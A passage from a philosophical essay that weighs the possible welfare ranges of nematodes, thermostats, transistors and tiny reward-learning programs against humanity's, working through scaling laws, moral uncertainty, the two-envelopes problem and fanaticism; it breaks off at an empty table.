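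We can learn little about the simple learner's range from its resolution. Its programmer could use the 256 values to represent scores from −1 to 1, or from −1,000 to 1,000. If the rest of the program divided the larger scores by a thousand, the learner would behave in exactly the same way. We therefore can't tell from the number of values which scale, if either, matches what the learner feels.

### Would evolution give simple animals intense pain?

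If resolution doesn't determine the range, perhaps evolution does. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which studies how much pain and pleasure animals experience, suggest weighing the disadvantages of extreme pain against its benefits. Intense pain can make an animal abandon feeding or mating to escape a mortal threat. It may also help a long-lived animal learn which dangers are worst. An animal with a short life and few possible responses would benefit less from such pain.

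Intense pain might also strain the body. Strong emotions involve hormones, the nervous system and motivation across the whole body, and prolonged distress can reduce growth and disrupt reproduction. If a mild feeling is enough to make a worm withdraw from danger, it may never have evolved the capacity to feel anything worse. Alonso and Schuck-Paim add that finer grades of mild feeling could largely set an animal's priorities without any extreme states.

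A commenter on their essay described two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred. When they are close to starving, Dolores feels severe pain and Mildred feels mild pain. Either pain is strong enough to make finding food the top priority, so the creatures behave in the same way. The commenter asked why evolution would favour Mildred, since the severe pain might persist by chance, much as people have protruding chins that may serve no purpose.

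Alonso accepted that this could happen if the extra pain had no downside, but didn't think we should assume that it has none. Some ways of producing intense pain may need more of the nervous system. The commenter also raised a possible downside: pain is sometimes a false alarm. Overwhelming pain does little harm to an animal that is about to die anyway, but it can seriously handicap an animal when nothing is wrong.

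The two sides agree on more than the story suggests. A reply in the discussion of *Might intense agony be widespread* argues that evolution gives us no reason to presume that simple animals feel intense pain, but adds that a scale with few grades can still cover a wide range. An animal with few competing needs might manage with a handful of grades, which could be mild or severe.

The biological demands of intense feeling give some reason to expect narrower ranges in simple animals, but they don't establish how much narrower. Alonso and Schuck-Paim present their framework as a qualitative tool. A worm whose worst pain was a thousandth as intense as ours would fit their argument well, but even at that intensity soil nematodes would have 60 million times humanity's weight if they were certainly sentient. The argument is weaker still for the simple learner, because storing a large penalty in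 a computer takes hardly more resources than storing a small one. If a larger penalty did produce a worse feeling, no biological constraint would limit how bad the feeling could get.

### Twenty-one steps of heat pain

We can put a number on the expansion account by counting how many grades of pain people can distinguish. Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947), in *Studies on Pain*, did this by focusing a lamp on their own ink-blackened foreheads for three seconds at a time. They looked for the smallest change in heat that a subject could recognise in two out of three trials.

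Pain began at 0.22 calories per second per square centimetre and stopped getting noticeably worse at about 0.68. The strongest exposures burned the skin, so the researchers switched to their forearms, where blisters were easier to treat. They counted 21 barely noticeable steps in pain between these two levels. The lowest step required about 3% more heat, and the highest required more than 40%.

To turn these steps into a scale of pain, Hardy and colleagues adopted an assumption from the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. Now suppose that each step also adds the same amount of welfare, in any mind, and that pleasure works in the same way. A system with only one step between neutral and its worst feeling then has

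1 / 21 ≈ 4.8%

of the human welfare range. If each soil nematode were such a system, nematodes together would have about 2.9 billion times humanity's weight if they were certainly sentient. In terms of neuron count, this corresponds to a scaling exponent of only about 0.15. If we give a one-step thermostat a 1% chance of being sentient, 2,100 thermostats have the same expected weight as a person.

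If nematodes are certainly sentient, each person's experience would need about 60 billion equal steps for humanity to tie with them. Vision, one of our most discriminating senses, has only about 570 steps of brightness between complete darkness and dazzling light.

The figure of 21 is uncertain, but the uncertainty is far too small to matter. Hardy and colleagues found that people could usually distinguish only every second step, which would raise the one-step system's share to about a tenth. *Discrediting the “Discrediting” of Psychophysics* (Nizami and Barnes, 2022) reports that other researchers had trouble reproducing the team's consistent pain thresholds. But the best-known critic, the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, objected to using those thresholds to test painkillers, not to the count of steps.

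*Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* reports that participants with low pain sensitivity needed larger rises in temperature than other participants before they reliably rated a stimulus as more painful. This could mean that they feel fewer grades of pain, but it doesn't show that their worst possible pain is milder.

### Are the steps equal?

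Higher steps seem to add about as much pain as lower ones. In a second *Studies on Pain* paper, Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1948) tested this by giving people a strong pain as a standard and asking them to rate other pains as fractions of it. The three researchers' average ratings matched the count of steps, and those of 70 medical students came close. A pain with twice as many steps felt about twice as strong. The same isn't true of loudness, where the steps are larger at high volumes.

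But the 1948 test measured the strength of the sensation, and Hardy and colleagues told subjects not to confuse this with overall distress. Distress also depends on how much of the body hurts, how long the pain might last and what it might mean. *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures* (1983) suggests that the difference between strength and distress matters. Patients with chronic pain and healthy volunteers rated heat applied to the forearm. Their ratings of how strong the heat felt followed a power law with an exponent of 2.1, while their ratings of how unpleasant it felt had an exponent of 3.8.

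Unpleasantness therefore rose roughly as strength to the power 3.8/2.1, or about 1.8, though this estimate is rough because the two experiments heated the skin differently. If strength is proportional to the number of steps, one step is about 1/250 as unpleasant as 21 steps, rather than 1/21. Even then, nematodes would have about 240 million times humanity's weight if they were certainly sentient.

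To produce a tie through unequal steps alone, the top step would have to be 60 billion times as bad as the bottom one. Spread evenly over the 20 increases between them, each increase would multiply the badness by

(60 billion)^(1/20) ≈ 3.5

At a 10% credence in nematode sentience, the factor is still about 3.1. It is hard to believe that a change people can barely notice makes a pain more than three times as bad.

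People can feel worse things than heat on a small patch of skin, so the human range may extend well beyond 21 steps. Suppose the worst human suffering is a thousand times as bad as the strongest heat pain. A one-step system would then have 1/21,000 of our range, and soil nematodes would outweigh us by nearly three million to one.

Counting grades can rank a machine above a person. An 8-bit value that can be positive or negative usually runs from −128 to 127, so the simple learner would have 128 steps below neutral, about six times as many as a person has for heat pain. A defender can reply that the learner doesn't feel the differences between its stored values, but then the number of grades a system represents isn't a good proxy for the range it feels.

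### Adding feelings or multiplying them

The most promising way to make richness matter more is to count different feelings together. A person can be in pain, frightened, lonely and thirsty at once, and a one-step system can't. Suppose a person has *k* independent kinds of bad feeling, each with 21 steps below neutral. There are two ways to compare the person with a system that has one step of one feeling:

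- If the feelings add, the person's worst state is 21 × *k* steps below neutral. The person would need about 2.9 billion kinds of bad feeling for humanity to tie with certainly sentient nematodes.
- If we count combinations, each feeling has 22 levels, including neutral, so the person has 22^k possible states, compared with two for the simple system. Nine kinds of feeling are enough for humanity to outweigh the nematodes.

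Richness would produce a steep fall in welfare if welfare range grew with the number of combinations of feelings a mind can experience, rather than with the sum of the feelings in its worst and best states. That premise is hard to defend, because most of the combinations are middling, such as slight thirst with moderate fear, and being able to have them doesn't make the worst combination any worse. Feelings can reinforce one another, as when fear makes pain harder to bear, but reinforcement would have to make the worst state billions of times worse to produce as steep a fall as counting combinations does.

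None of these researchers defends that premise. Birch and colleagues reject a single scale, Lee argues for degrees of consciousness without tying them to welfare, and Alonso and Schuck-Paim treat range and resolution as separate questions. Shevlin's expansion account would at least link more grades to a wider range, but Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it to compression. Integrated information theory comes closest to counting combinations, but only as a measure of consciousness. Trammell's experience size doesn't support the premise either, because it is separate from detail.

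## When the scaling law itself is uncertain

Nobody has shown which scaling law is right, so anyone who weighs nematodes against people should give some credence to several. That is enough to bring swamping back, because the expected-value sum uses a nematode's average welfare range across the laws, weighted by how likely each one is. A gentle law, under which welfare range shrinks slowly as complexity falls, can dominate that average even if it is probably false.

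### A floor under the average

Suppose a defender of the scaling reply is 99% sure that welfare falls so steeply that a nematode can feel practically nothing. The other 1% goes to flat scaling, which gives a sentient nematode the full human welfare range. The average is then

0.99 × (almost 0) + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

There are about 6 × 10^10 soil nematodes per person. If they are certainly sentient, the 1% credence in flat scaling gives each one an average weight of about 1% of a human's, so together they have about 6 × 10^8 times humanity's weight. Making the steep law steeper barely lowers this total, because that law already contributes almost nothing to the average.

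The credence in flat scaling would have to be below about 2 × 10^−11 to keep that floor from putting nematodes ahead. That is roughly the chance of tossing 36 heads in a row. Giving nematodes a 10% chance of being sentient raises the limit only to about one in six billion. For the world's bacteria, which are far more numerous, the limit is about one in 10^20.

Other gentle laws set floors too. The table assumes that nematodes are certainly sentient.

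| Scaling exponent | Nematodes' weight if the law is true (humanity = 1) | Credence at which this law alone produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 60 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| 0.188 | 1.5 billion | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 million | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 1 (linear) | 169 | 1 in 169 |

Even a defender who doesn't favor flat scaling has this problem. Suppose their best guess for the exponent is 1.5, well above the break-even value of 1.26, and their uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. They are then 83% confident that humanity outweighs soil nematodes. But averaging over the whole distribution gives nematodes more than a thousand times humanity's weight. Each reduction of 0.1 in the exponent multiplies a nematode's welfare range by about seven, so most of the nematodes' expected weight comes from exponents below 0.5, which the defender thinks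 have only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being correct.

### The 2026 debate about welfare ranges

Participants in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether we know enough to justify even a 1% credence in flat scaling. Buhler (2026) opened the debate in April with *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*. People who want to prioritise very simple animals usually point to their numbers and to evidence that they are sentient. Buhler objected that we could be certain that shrimps and insects feel pain and still think they feel too little for their numbers to make up the difference. Advocates therefore need evidence about welfare ranges, which is much harder to get. Buhler did not claim that the ranges are tiny, and thought that people who prioritise complex animals have the same burden of proof.

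Derek Shiller, who has worked on Rethink Priorities' welfare estimates, replied that advocates don't need such evidence and can presume a reasonable probability that the range isn't tiny, as long as no significant evidence counts against it. We have no good theory of how neurons produce welfare, so Shiller thinks it would be very unreasonable to be confident that simpler brains have much smaller ranges.

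Shiller leans towards a functionalist view of pleasure and pain, on which a pain's badness depends on the role it plays, such as how strongly it grabs an animal's attention. On this view, a shrimp's small brain is a good reason to doubt that the shrimp feels anything, but gives us little reason to think its feelings are faint if it is sentient. The floor argument requires only that this view be a serious possibility.

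Buhler agreed that the available evidence shouldn't move us far from wherever we start, so the dispute is about the starting point. Buhler suspected Shiller of relying on a principle of indifference, which tells us to treat cases alike when we know of no relevant difference between them. Philosophers have criticised this principle partly because its answers depend on how we divide up the cases. Buhler asked why we should apply it to whole brains rather than, say, to cells. A small nematode has roughly a thousand cells, so if we weighted cells equally instead of brains, soil nematodes would outweigh humanity by about two to one rather than 60 billion to one.

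Grilo raised a different objection to the floor argument. People who average over several models usually give each one a weight of at least a few per cent, however little they know. Grilo complained that such weights are close to arbitrary, and that *Weighing Animal Welfare* seems to devote only one line to its own, including the 10% for the equality model.

Grilo illustrated the danger with gravity, which weakens with distance raised to the power −2. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds to choose between exponents of −2, −20 and −200, and 60%, 20% and 20% pick them respectively. Their average answer is −45.2, which is absurd, and we should conclude that the children have no idea. We can dismiss −200 because physicists have measured gravity's exponent. Nobody has measured the exponent for welfare, so we can't dismiss flat scaling in the same way. The example is a good reason to distrust a 10% or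 1% probability of flat scaling, but not to replace it with one in 60 billion.

In the debate, Grilo called any exponent from 0 to 2 on neuron count a reasonable best guess. If we spread our credence evenly over that range, the average exponent is 1, but exponents near 0 dominate the average welfare range. A nematode's average welfare range is then about 1/39 of a person's, about the same as under the 0.188 slope.

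To avoid this, Grilo suggested that a model's weight should shrink roughly as fast as its consequences grow. If three models give an animal welfare ranges of 10^−100, 10^−10 and 1, their weights might be close to 1, 10^−10 and 10^−100. The weighted average is then about 10^−20, and soil nematodes together count for less than a billionth as much as humanity.

This rule would protect the scaling reply, but it is hard to justify. Grilo finds it very counterintuitive that a human the size of a galaxy would have no more welfare than an ordinary one. That is a fair reason to doubt flat scaling, but not to give it a credence of 10^−100. The rule also depends on the unit we use. If we measure welfare in animal welfare ranges, the model with the most extreme consequences is the one on which a person has 10^100 times the animal's range, so the same rule would have us treat that model as almost impossible.

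### Human units and nematode units

Changing the unit is also a problem for the floor argument. Suppose we give even odds to flat and linear scaling, and can prevent an hour of pain for either one person or a million nematodes. Assume that all of them are certainly sentient and that the pain takes up the same share of each one's range.

In human units, a nematode's range is either 1 or one part in 358 million, averaging about 0.5. The million nematodes together then count as much as 500,000 people, so we should help them. In nematode units, a person's range is either 1 or 358 million, averaging about 179 million. The person then outweighs the million nematodes by 179 to one, so we should help the person.

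For the whole soil population, the verdict changes only if the alternative to flat scaling has an exponent above about 1.3, because linear scaling already favours the nematodes:

| Even odds between | Result in human units | Result in nematode units |
|---|---|---|
| Flat scaling and an exponent of 1 | Nematodes lead by 30 billion to 1 | Nematodes lead by 337 to 1 |
| Flat scaling and an exponent of 1.5 | Nematodes lead by 30 billion to 1 | Humanity leads by 56 to 1 |

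If we measure welfare in nematode units instead, even a small probability of steep scaling keeps the expected weight of people from falling below a minimum. Someone who is 99% sure of flat scaling and gives 1% to an exponent of 1.5 would still find that humanity slightly outweighs nematodes.

Tomasik described this problem in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering. It is named after a puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and may switch. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which would make it worth 1.25 times as much on average. But after you switched, the same reasoning would favor switching back.

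According to Ackermans (2025), one mistake in arguments of this kind is ignoring that the unit of measurement can vary. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, "the amount in your envelope" refers to $10 when switching would gain you $10, and to $20 when it would lose you $10. The gain and the loss are equal, so there is no reason to switch.

The same conflict arose when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was deciding how to allocate money, as Holden Karnofsky explained in 2018. On one view a chicken has at least 1% of a person's moral weight, and on the other it has none. If we measure in human lives, a credence of more than 10% in the first view gives chickens an expected weight of more than 0.1% of a person's, which would probably direct a great deal of money to them. If we measure in chicken lives, a person is worth either at most 100 chickens or an astronomical number, so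 a credence of more than 10% in the second view has much the same effect as certainty in it. Karnofsky found human units more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing them.

St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for treating human welfare as fixed and animal welfare as the unknown. We know how bad our own pain is by feeling it, and discovering that we have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion wouldn't make it any better or worse. We understand other animals' pain only by comparison with ours. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, defends Rethink Priorities' use of human units in the same way, arguing that learning the true ratio between human and chicken suffering shouldn't make a migraine feel any better.

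If this is right, human units are the correct ones and the floor argument stands.

Commenters on Shiller's post raised a problem about symmetry. One of them, titotal, imagined that a human and an alien have each lost a crewmate in space and can rescue only one. Both assume that welfare is proportional to neuron count. The human reasons that the alien crewmate has a 50% chance of having the same number of neurons as a human, a 25% chance of having a tenth as many, and a 25% chance of having ten times as many. On average, that is about three times as many, so the human wants to save the alien crewmate. The alien reasons the same way and wants to save the human crewmate. Their situations are the same, so it seems wrong for either to favour the other's crewmate.

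Shiller answered that their situations do differ, because each knows only one kind of life from experience. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that if experience is evidence, we should treat it like other evidence. That would mean asking how bad we would have expected pain to be before ever feeling any, and counting people for more if it turned out worse. Finnveden had never seen anyone try this and suspected that it doesn't make sense.

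The alien case gives us some reason to be wary of human units, but nematode units are worse. Nematodes may feel nothing, and as St. Jules points out about chickens, a unit that might be zero makes everyone else's expected weight infinite or undefined. Nematode units also wouldn't keep people from being swamped. Tomasik notes that welfare might grow with the square of neuron count, exponentially, or even faster. Anyone who takes the most extreme of these possibilities seriously would find that people hardly matter compared with a tiny chance of creating an astronomically large mind.

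Grilo proposed using a geometric mean, which gives the same ratio whichever unit is chosen. With power laws, this amounts to averaging the exponents. A credence of 1% in flat scaling and 99% in an exponent of 1.5 gives an average exponent of 1.485, and soil nematodes together then have only about 1% of humanity's weight. The scaling reply would then work, but Shiller doubts that any average of the ratios alone can be right.

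A lottery shows the problem with using the geometric mean. A ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1 million and a 99% chance of paying $1 pays about $10,000 on average, but the geometric mean of its payouts is about $1.15. Someone who valued tickets by the geometric mean would refuse to pay $2 for it.

### Are we uncertain about facts or about values?

Tomasik accepts averaging when the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose we have decided that pleasure consists of neurons firing in certain parts of the brain, but we don't know how many fire in an elephant. We then have a single scale of value and can average over the possible counts.

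If we are unsure how much to *care* about a small brain, we have to average two scales of value. Multiplying every number on one scale by 1,000 doesn't change how that scale ranks our options, but it does change the average, so we can get whichever answer we like by choosing the multiplier. Because Tomasik sees the weight of brain size as partly a moral question, he concludes that no calculation of expected moral value can settle it.

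Shiller replies that Rethink Priorities avoided the problem by assuming hedonism throughout. Its models differ on how brain size or behaviour relates to the intensity of feelings. This is a factual question if there is a fact about how intense an animal's feelings are. St. Jules accepts averaging for many such questions, but not all. In the 2026 debate, for example, he suspected that no empirical fact determines whether a mind with more units of attention has more welfare.

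To the extent that the uncertainty is moral, we need some other way to decide. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament whose factions represent the different views and bargain over how to use resources. Open Philanthropy planned to do something similar by dividing its money into separate budgets for different views. In the simplest version, each view gets a share of the money equal to our credence in it. If we have 1% credence in flat scaling, we then spend 1% of the money on nematodes rather than all of it.

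This partly rescues the scaling reply. Small welfare ranges would still be the reason for putting people first, and the reply would need only most of our credence rather than near certainty. But we would need good reason to give steep scaling that much credence. If we gave 30% to flat scaling, 40% to linear scaling and 30% to an exponent of 1.5, and considered nematodes certainly sentient, the first two views would both favour nematodes and would together determine how 70% of the money is spent. We would also have to give up the reply's original claim that people come first in a single expected-value sum.

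### When theories that include thermostats make their feelings faint

A defender who wants to keep the single sum can question how we calculate it. It is a mistake to multiply the credence that a system is sentient by a separately calculated average welfare range if the same theories affect both numbers.

We can compare what two invented theories imply about a thermostat. On the broad theory, with 10% credence, everything that processes information feels something, in proportion to how much it processes. The thermostat is therefore sentient, and it has a trillionth of the human welfare range. On the narrow theory, with 90% credence, only systems with the right organisation feel anything, and they all have the same welfare range. The thermostat lacks that organisation, so it isn't sentient, but if it were, it would have the full human range.

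If we average separately, the credence that the thermostat is sentient is 0.1, and its average welfare range is

0.1 × 10^−12 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.9

The product is 0.09, so eleven thermostats would have nearly the weight of a person. But that combines the sentience from one theory with the welfare range from the other. The correct method is to multiply within each theory first:

0.1 × 1 × 10^−12 + 0.9 × 0 × 1 = 10^−13

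The first method overstates the thermostat's weight by a factor of 900 billion. In general, the expected weight is the sum, over all theories, of

credence in the theory × chance of sentience on that theory × welfare range on that theory

The floor therefore depends on the probability that both flat scaling is true and the system is sentient. A high credence in flat scaling does not raise the floor if the theories that support it imply that the system is not sentient.

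Some theories fit this pattern. If experience accompanies all information, as Chalmers suggests, then a thermostat has an experience with almost no structure. Under integrated information theory, a loop of two units can be conscious, but with a very small Φ. Shiller's functionalist view also fits, because it treats simplicity as counting mainly against being sentient and hardly at all against having strong feelings.

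But to prevent swamping by nematodes, the pattern must have almost no exceptions. Suppose that, on the narrow theory, there is a one in a thousand chance that nematodes have the right organisation. The theory then adds 0.9 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0009 to a nematode's expected weight, which gives soil nematodes 54 million times humanity's weight. For a tie, the chance would have to be about one in 54 billion. We might be that confident that a thermostat lacks the right organisation, but it is much harder to be that confident about an animal that has a few hundred neurons and can learn.

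A theory can also attribute feelings to very simple systems without implying that those feelings are faint. In the same debate, Alfredo Parra defended a combination of panpsychism and the "symmetry theory of valence," on which how good or bad a physical system feels depends on how symmetrical it is. Parra presents this as a rough sketch of a theory in its infancy. A very simple system can be highly symmetrical, so on this theory its feelings need not be faint. If we gave such a theory 0.1% credence, and it implied that nematodes have a tenth of the human welfare range, nematodes together would have six million times humanity's weight.

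Grilo considered a formula in which welfare range equals the probability of sentience raised to some power. With a power of 5, a 10% chance of sentience implies a welfare range of 0.1^5 = 0.00001, or one millionth after multiplying by the chance of sentience. Soil nematodes would still have about 60,000 times humanity's total weight, and the two totals would be equal only with a power of nearly 10. Grilo saw no clear reason why welfare range and the probability of sentience should be related this way, and Buhler called the relationship "very indeterminate."

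Of the replies, dependence preserves the original defence best, because people still come first in an ordinary sum and the reason is still that simple systems feel very little. It corrects a real error, and the correction may be enormous for thermostats. But for the reply to work for nematodes, the defender would have to be almost certain that every theory on which nematodes feel anything gives them a tiny welfare range.

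### Refusing to name a number

Buhler suggested that ignorance may not justify any precise credence. Some philosophers represent such ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. On a common version of this view, one option is better than another only if it is better under every probability in the set.

Buhler suggested, as a possible starting point, that the welfare range of each non-human species could be anywhere between zero and X, where X is 1 or slightly more. If X is 1 and nematodes are certainly sentient, soil nematodes together have between zero and 60 billion times humanity's weight. They outweigh humanity on some assumptions but not on others, so neither can be ranked above the other.

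Using a set of probabilities instead of a single one avoids swamping only if the set extends low enough. Suppose we can say only that the probability of flat scaling is between 0.1% and 20%. Even the lowest figure gives nematodes at least 60 million times humanity's weight, so they outweigh humanity at every probability in the set. We can stay undecided only if the set includes a probability below one in 60 billion. Buhler thinks our ignorance may justify including such extreme values, whereas Shiller thinks it rules out being that confident that flat scaling is false.

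Even when imprecision works, it replaces the scaling reply instead of supporting it. Defenders of the reply hold that a nematode's welfare range *is* tiny, while Buhler argues that we may not be able to say whether it is. If we can't, people have no more claim to priority than nematodes do. Buhler accepts that this would leave many of our trade-offs between species unjustified, and says that anyone who finds such agnosticism unacceptable has to start from a more precise view. The most defensible choice might be to count every individual roughly equally, which is also the choice most favourable to nematodes.

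### Ignoring very small chances

We could instead leave very improbable possibilities out of the sum. But this wouldn't exclude flat scaling if we give it a 1% credence, since nobody who ignores tiny probabilities thinks 1% is small enough to ignore. A defender of the scaling reply would first have to argue that the credence should be much lower.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't help much even in the bell-curve case, where the credence in gentle scaling was already tiny. If the defender ignores the lowest exponents, up to a total probability of one in 10,000, the remaining exponents still give nematodes about 190 times humanity's weight. To reach a tie, the defender would have to ignore more than 4% of the curve, and few people would be comfortable ignoring a 4% chance of a disaster.

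Any threshold also needs a rule for grouping possibilities. Without one, we could divide the range of exponents so finely that each slice has a probability below the threshold, and we would have to ignore them all, including the steep ones.

People often act on small chances, too. Grilo calculates that driving 10 kilometres in Great Britain without a seatbelt has about a one in 73 million chance of causing an additional death. That chance is roughly 800 times the credence in flat scaling needed to put nematodes level with humanity.

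Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that refusing to be moved by tiny chances has serious drawbacks of its own. It starts with a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly save a life by providing bednets against malaria. The second studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and there is a minute chance that the same donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Most people would save the life. Wilkinson defends a form of fanaticism on which, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of some larger benefit would be better.

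One argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain, smaller benefit proceeds by small steps. It seems reasonable to give up a certain benefit for a 90% chance of one a million times as large, and then to accept another cut of a tenth in the probability for another enormous increase. After 236 such cuts, the probability is below one in 60 billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the certain benefit. To avoid that result, we have to refuse at least one of the trades, no matter how large the increase.

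Wilkinson's strongest objections to rejecting fanaticism concern events that our choices can't affect. The total value already in the world can change how those who reject fanaticism rank two gambles, so their choice must sometimes depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. In many cases they also fail to rank the gambles as they already know they would if they learned more. Other philosophers have objected to the Egyptian argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

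These arguments don't make it any easier to believe that a nematode's interests should override a person's because of a theory with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, but they show that using a threshold to avoid that conclusion has problems of its own. According to a *Summary* of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney offers a less demanding alternative, which he calls permissivism. On this view, our preferences between such gambles can be incomplete, so we need not be either fanatical or anti-fanatical.

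A rule of ignoring small chances would mostly replace the scaling reply. Steep scaling would still have to be the most likely law, or ignoring the alternatives wouldn't make human welfare outweigh that of nematodes. But the rule would be what kept nematodes from swamping humanity, and it could also exclude them because they are very unlikely to be sentient, however much they would feel if they were.

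## Simple machines and the choice of how many to run

Actual thermostats are probably too few to swamp humanity. They control central heating in 85% of American households, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Most homes have central thermostats on heating and cooling equipment* (2014). The agency's *One in eight U.S. homes uses a programmed thermostat* (2017) puts the number of households at 118 million, which implies about 100 million thermostats. In the European Union, nearly 250 million radiators have thermostatic valves more than 20 years old, according to BEAMA, a British trade association of electrical equipment makers. Cooling adds far more, since the International Institute of Refrigeration (2025) counts about 5.4 billion refrigeration systems in operation, nearly all of which need something like a thermostat to switch the cooling on and off.

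These counts add up to about 5.75 billion, compared with eight billion people. A population smaller than humanity can outweigh it only if its members have larger welfare ranges than ours. Even if we were certain that all 5.75 billion thermostats were sentient and had the full human welfare range, they would have about 72% of our weight. With a 1% credence that they are sentient, they would have about 0.7%.

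The real total is probably higher, because these figures leave out ovens, water heaters, cars and most of the world's central heating. But at a 1% credence, it would take 800 billion thermostats, or 100 per person, to match humanity, even if each had the full human range.

Thermostats could still matter a good deal. With a scaling exponent of 0.188 and a 1% credence, 5.75 billion of them have the expected weight of about half a million people.

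### Controllers, chips and transistors

Many other devices are about as simple as a thermostat, and some are far more numerous. A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, like those that run washing machines and car windows. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) reports that tens of billions of the simpler kinds ship each year. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast that microcontrollers would sell for an average of $1.01 that year. Arm, which designs processors for other companies, reports that its customers had shipped more than 350 billion chips by March 2026. Deloitte estimates that nearly a trillion chips of all kinds were sold in 2023.

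Each chip contains many transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. *13 Sextillion & Counting* (Laws, 2018) reports an estimate that the industry had shipped 1.3 × 10^22 transistors by 2018. The table assigns each unit the full human welfare range and a 1% chance of being sentient.

| Unit counted | Number | Number per person | Expected weight (humanity = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration systems | 5.4 billion | 0.7 | 0.007 |
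| Arm-based chips shipped by March 2026 | 350 billion | 44 | 0.4 |
| All chips sold in 2023 | 1 trillion | 125 | 1.25 |
| Transistors shipped by 2018 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.6 trillion | 16 billion |

The last three rows count devices sold, many of which no longer work, but this matters much less than the choice of unit. Counting transistors instead of chips multiplies the expected weight by about ten billion, although the two rows describe much the same kind of hardware. A single NVIDIA Rubin AI processor has 336 billion transistors, or 42 for every person alive.

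A transistor is a poor candidate for a mind. It has two states, while Chalmers's thermostat has three, and by itself it doesn't regulate anything. It is even simpler than the logic gates that Bostrom ruled out, so a 1% credence is probably much too high. But at the full human range, a credence of one in 1.6 trillion would be enough for a tie, and anyone who takes seriously the idea that experience accompanies all information will find it hard to hold a credence that low.

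The scaling reply works better for transistors than for worms. If we count a transistor as one neuron, the break-even exponent for the 2018 total is 1.12 if transistors are certainly sentient and 0.93 if we give their sentience a 1% credence. The figures for soil nematodes are 1.26 and 1.03. But the number of transistors keeps growing, and each tenfold increase raises the break-even exponent by about 0.09.

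### Dividing a fixed amount of hardware

Climate, soil and food determine how many nematodes there are, but people choose how many programs to run. They can also choose between running a few large programs or many small ones on the same machines.

Suppose we divide an amount of computing power *C*, measured in human brains, into C/c minds of size *c*, each with a welfare range of c^b. As when we split a brain, the total depends on the exponent:

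(C / c) × c^b = C × c^(b−1)

Under this fixed-budget rule, an exponent below 1 favours the smallest minds, an exponent above 1 favours a single large one, and if the exponent is exactly 1, size makes no difference.

The effect is large because software can vary so much in size. If we replace one mind with a billion minds, each a billionth of its size, total welfare changes as follows:

| Scaling exponent | Total welfare after the division (before = 1) |
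|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion |
| 0.188 | 20 million |
| 0.5 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1/180 |
| 2 | 1 billionth |

This assumes that the small minds are as likely to be sentient as the large one. If they are only a hundredth as likely, every figure in the table falls a hundredfold, and the exponent at which division makes no difference drops from 1 to 0.78. Doubt about whether small minds are sentient therefore reduces the advantage of division, but less than it might seem to, because division increases the number of minds a billionfold.

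We can use the same rule to calculate how much hardware would match humanity's total welfare. With an exponent of 0.188, about 400 human brains' worth of computing power would be enough if we divided it into minds a billionth of our size and they were certainly sentient. With an exponent of 1.25, it would take 1.4 trillion brains' worth. Swamping by small programs therefore requires far more hardware when scaling is steep, but it remains possible. Total welfare still doubles whenever the hardware doubles, and nothing comparable to the amount of soil on Earth limits how much hardware people can build.

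### A learner with four numbers

A thermostat follows a fixed rule. A program that learns from reward is only slightly more complicated, but it is somewhat more likely to have feelings, because pleasure and pain may exist partly to help animals learn.

Reinforcement learning is a way for a program to find out which actions bring the most reward. *Machine Learning-Driven Intelligent Memory System Design* (2026) describes a simple version called SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Imagine a program that can be in two states, light and dark, and can take two actions, stay and move. It stores four numbers, one for each combination of state and action. Each number, or Q-value, is an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow. At every step the program does the following:

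1. It takes an action and receives a reward, *r*.
2. It observes the new state and picks its next action, usually the one with the higher Q-value.
3. It corrects the Q-value of the action it has just taken.

The correction is

new Q = Q + α × (r + γ × Q′ − Q)

Here Q′ is the estimate for the next state and action. The learning rate α controls how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ controls how much later rewards count. Suppose Q is 0.5, Q′ is 0.6, the reward is 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The part in brackets is then 1 + 0.54 − 0.5 = 1.04, and Q rises to 0.604.

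The bracketed number is positive when things go better than the program predicted and negative when they go worse. If such a small program felt anything good or bad, this number would be a natural place to look for it. But the number only weakly resembles pleasure or disappointment, since it only adjusts one of four stored values.

The correction takes two multiplications and three additions or subtractions. Finding the stored values and comparing the two actions brings the total to around ten operations per update. A Rubin processor can perform up to 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 operations per second, on very short numbers. If each learner updates ten times per second, that would be enough for 5 × 10^14 learners, or more than 60,000 for every person on Earth.

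Memory imposes a tighter limit. With one byte for each Q-value and one for the current state and action, a learner takes five bytes. A chip with 250 gigabytes of memory could therefore hold 50 billion learners, about six for every person on Earth. Updating them all ten times a second would use about one ten-thousandth of Rubin's peak arithmetic, although moving the data in and out of memory would slow the updates.

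To see what those learners would weigh, suppose that each Q-value counts as one neuron and that the learners have a 1% chance of being sentient:

| Scaling exponent | Weight of one full chip, in people | Chips needed to match humanity |
|---|---|---|
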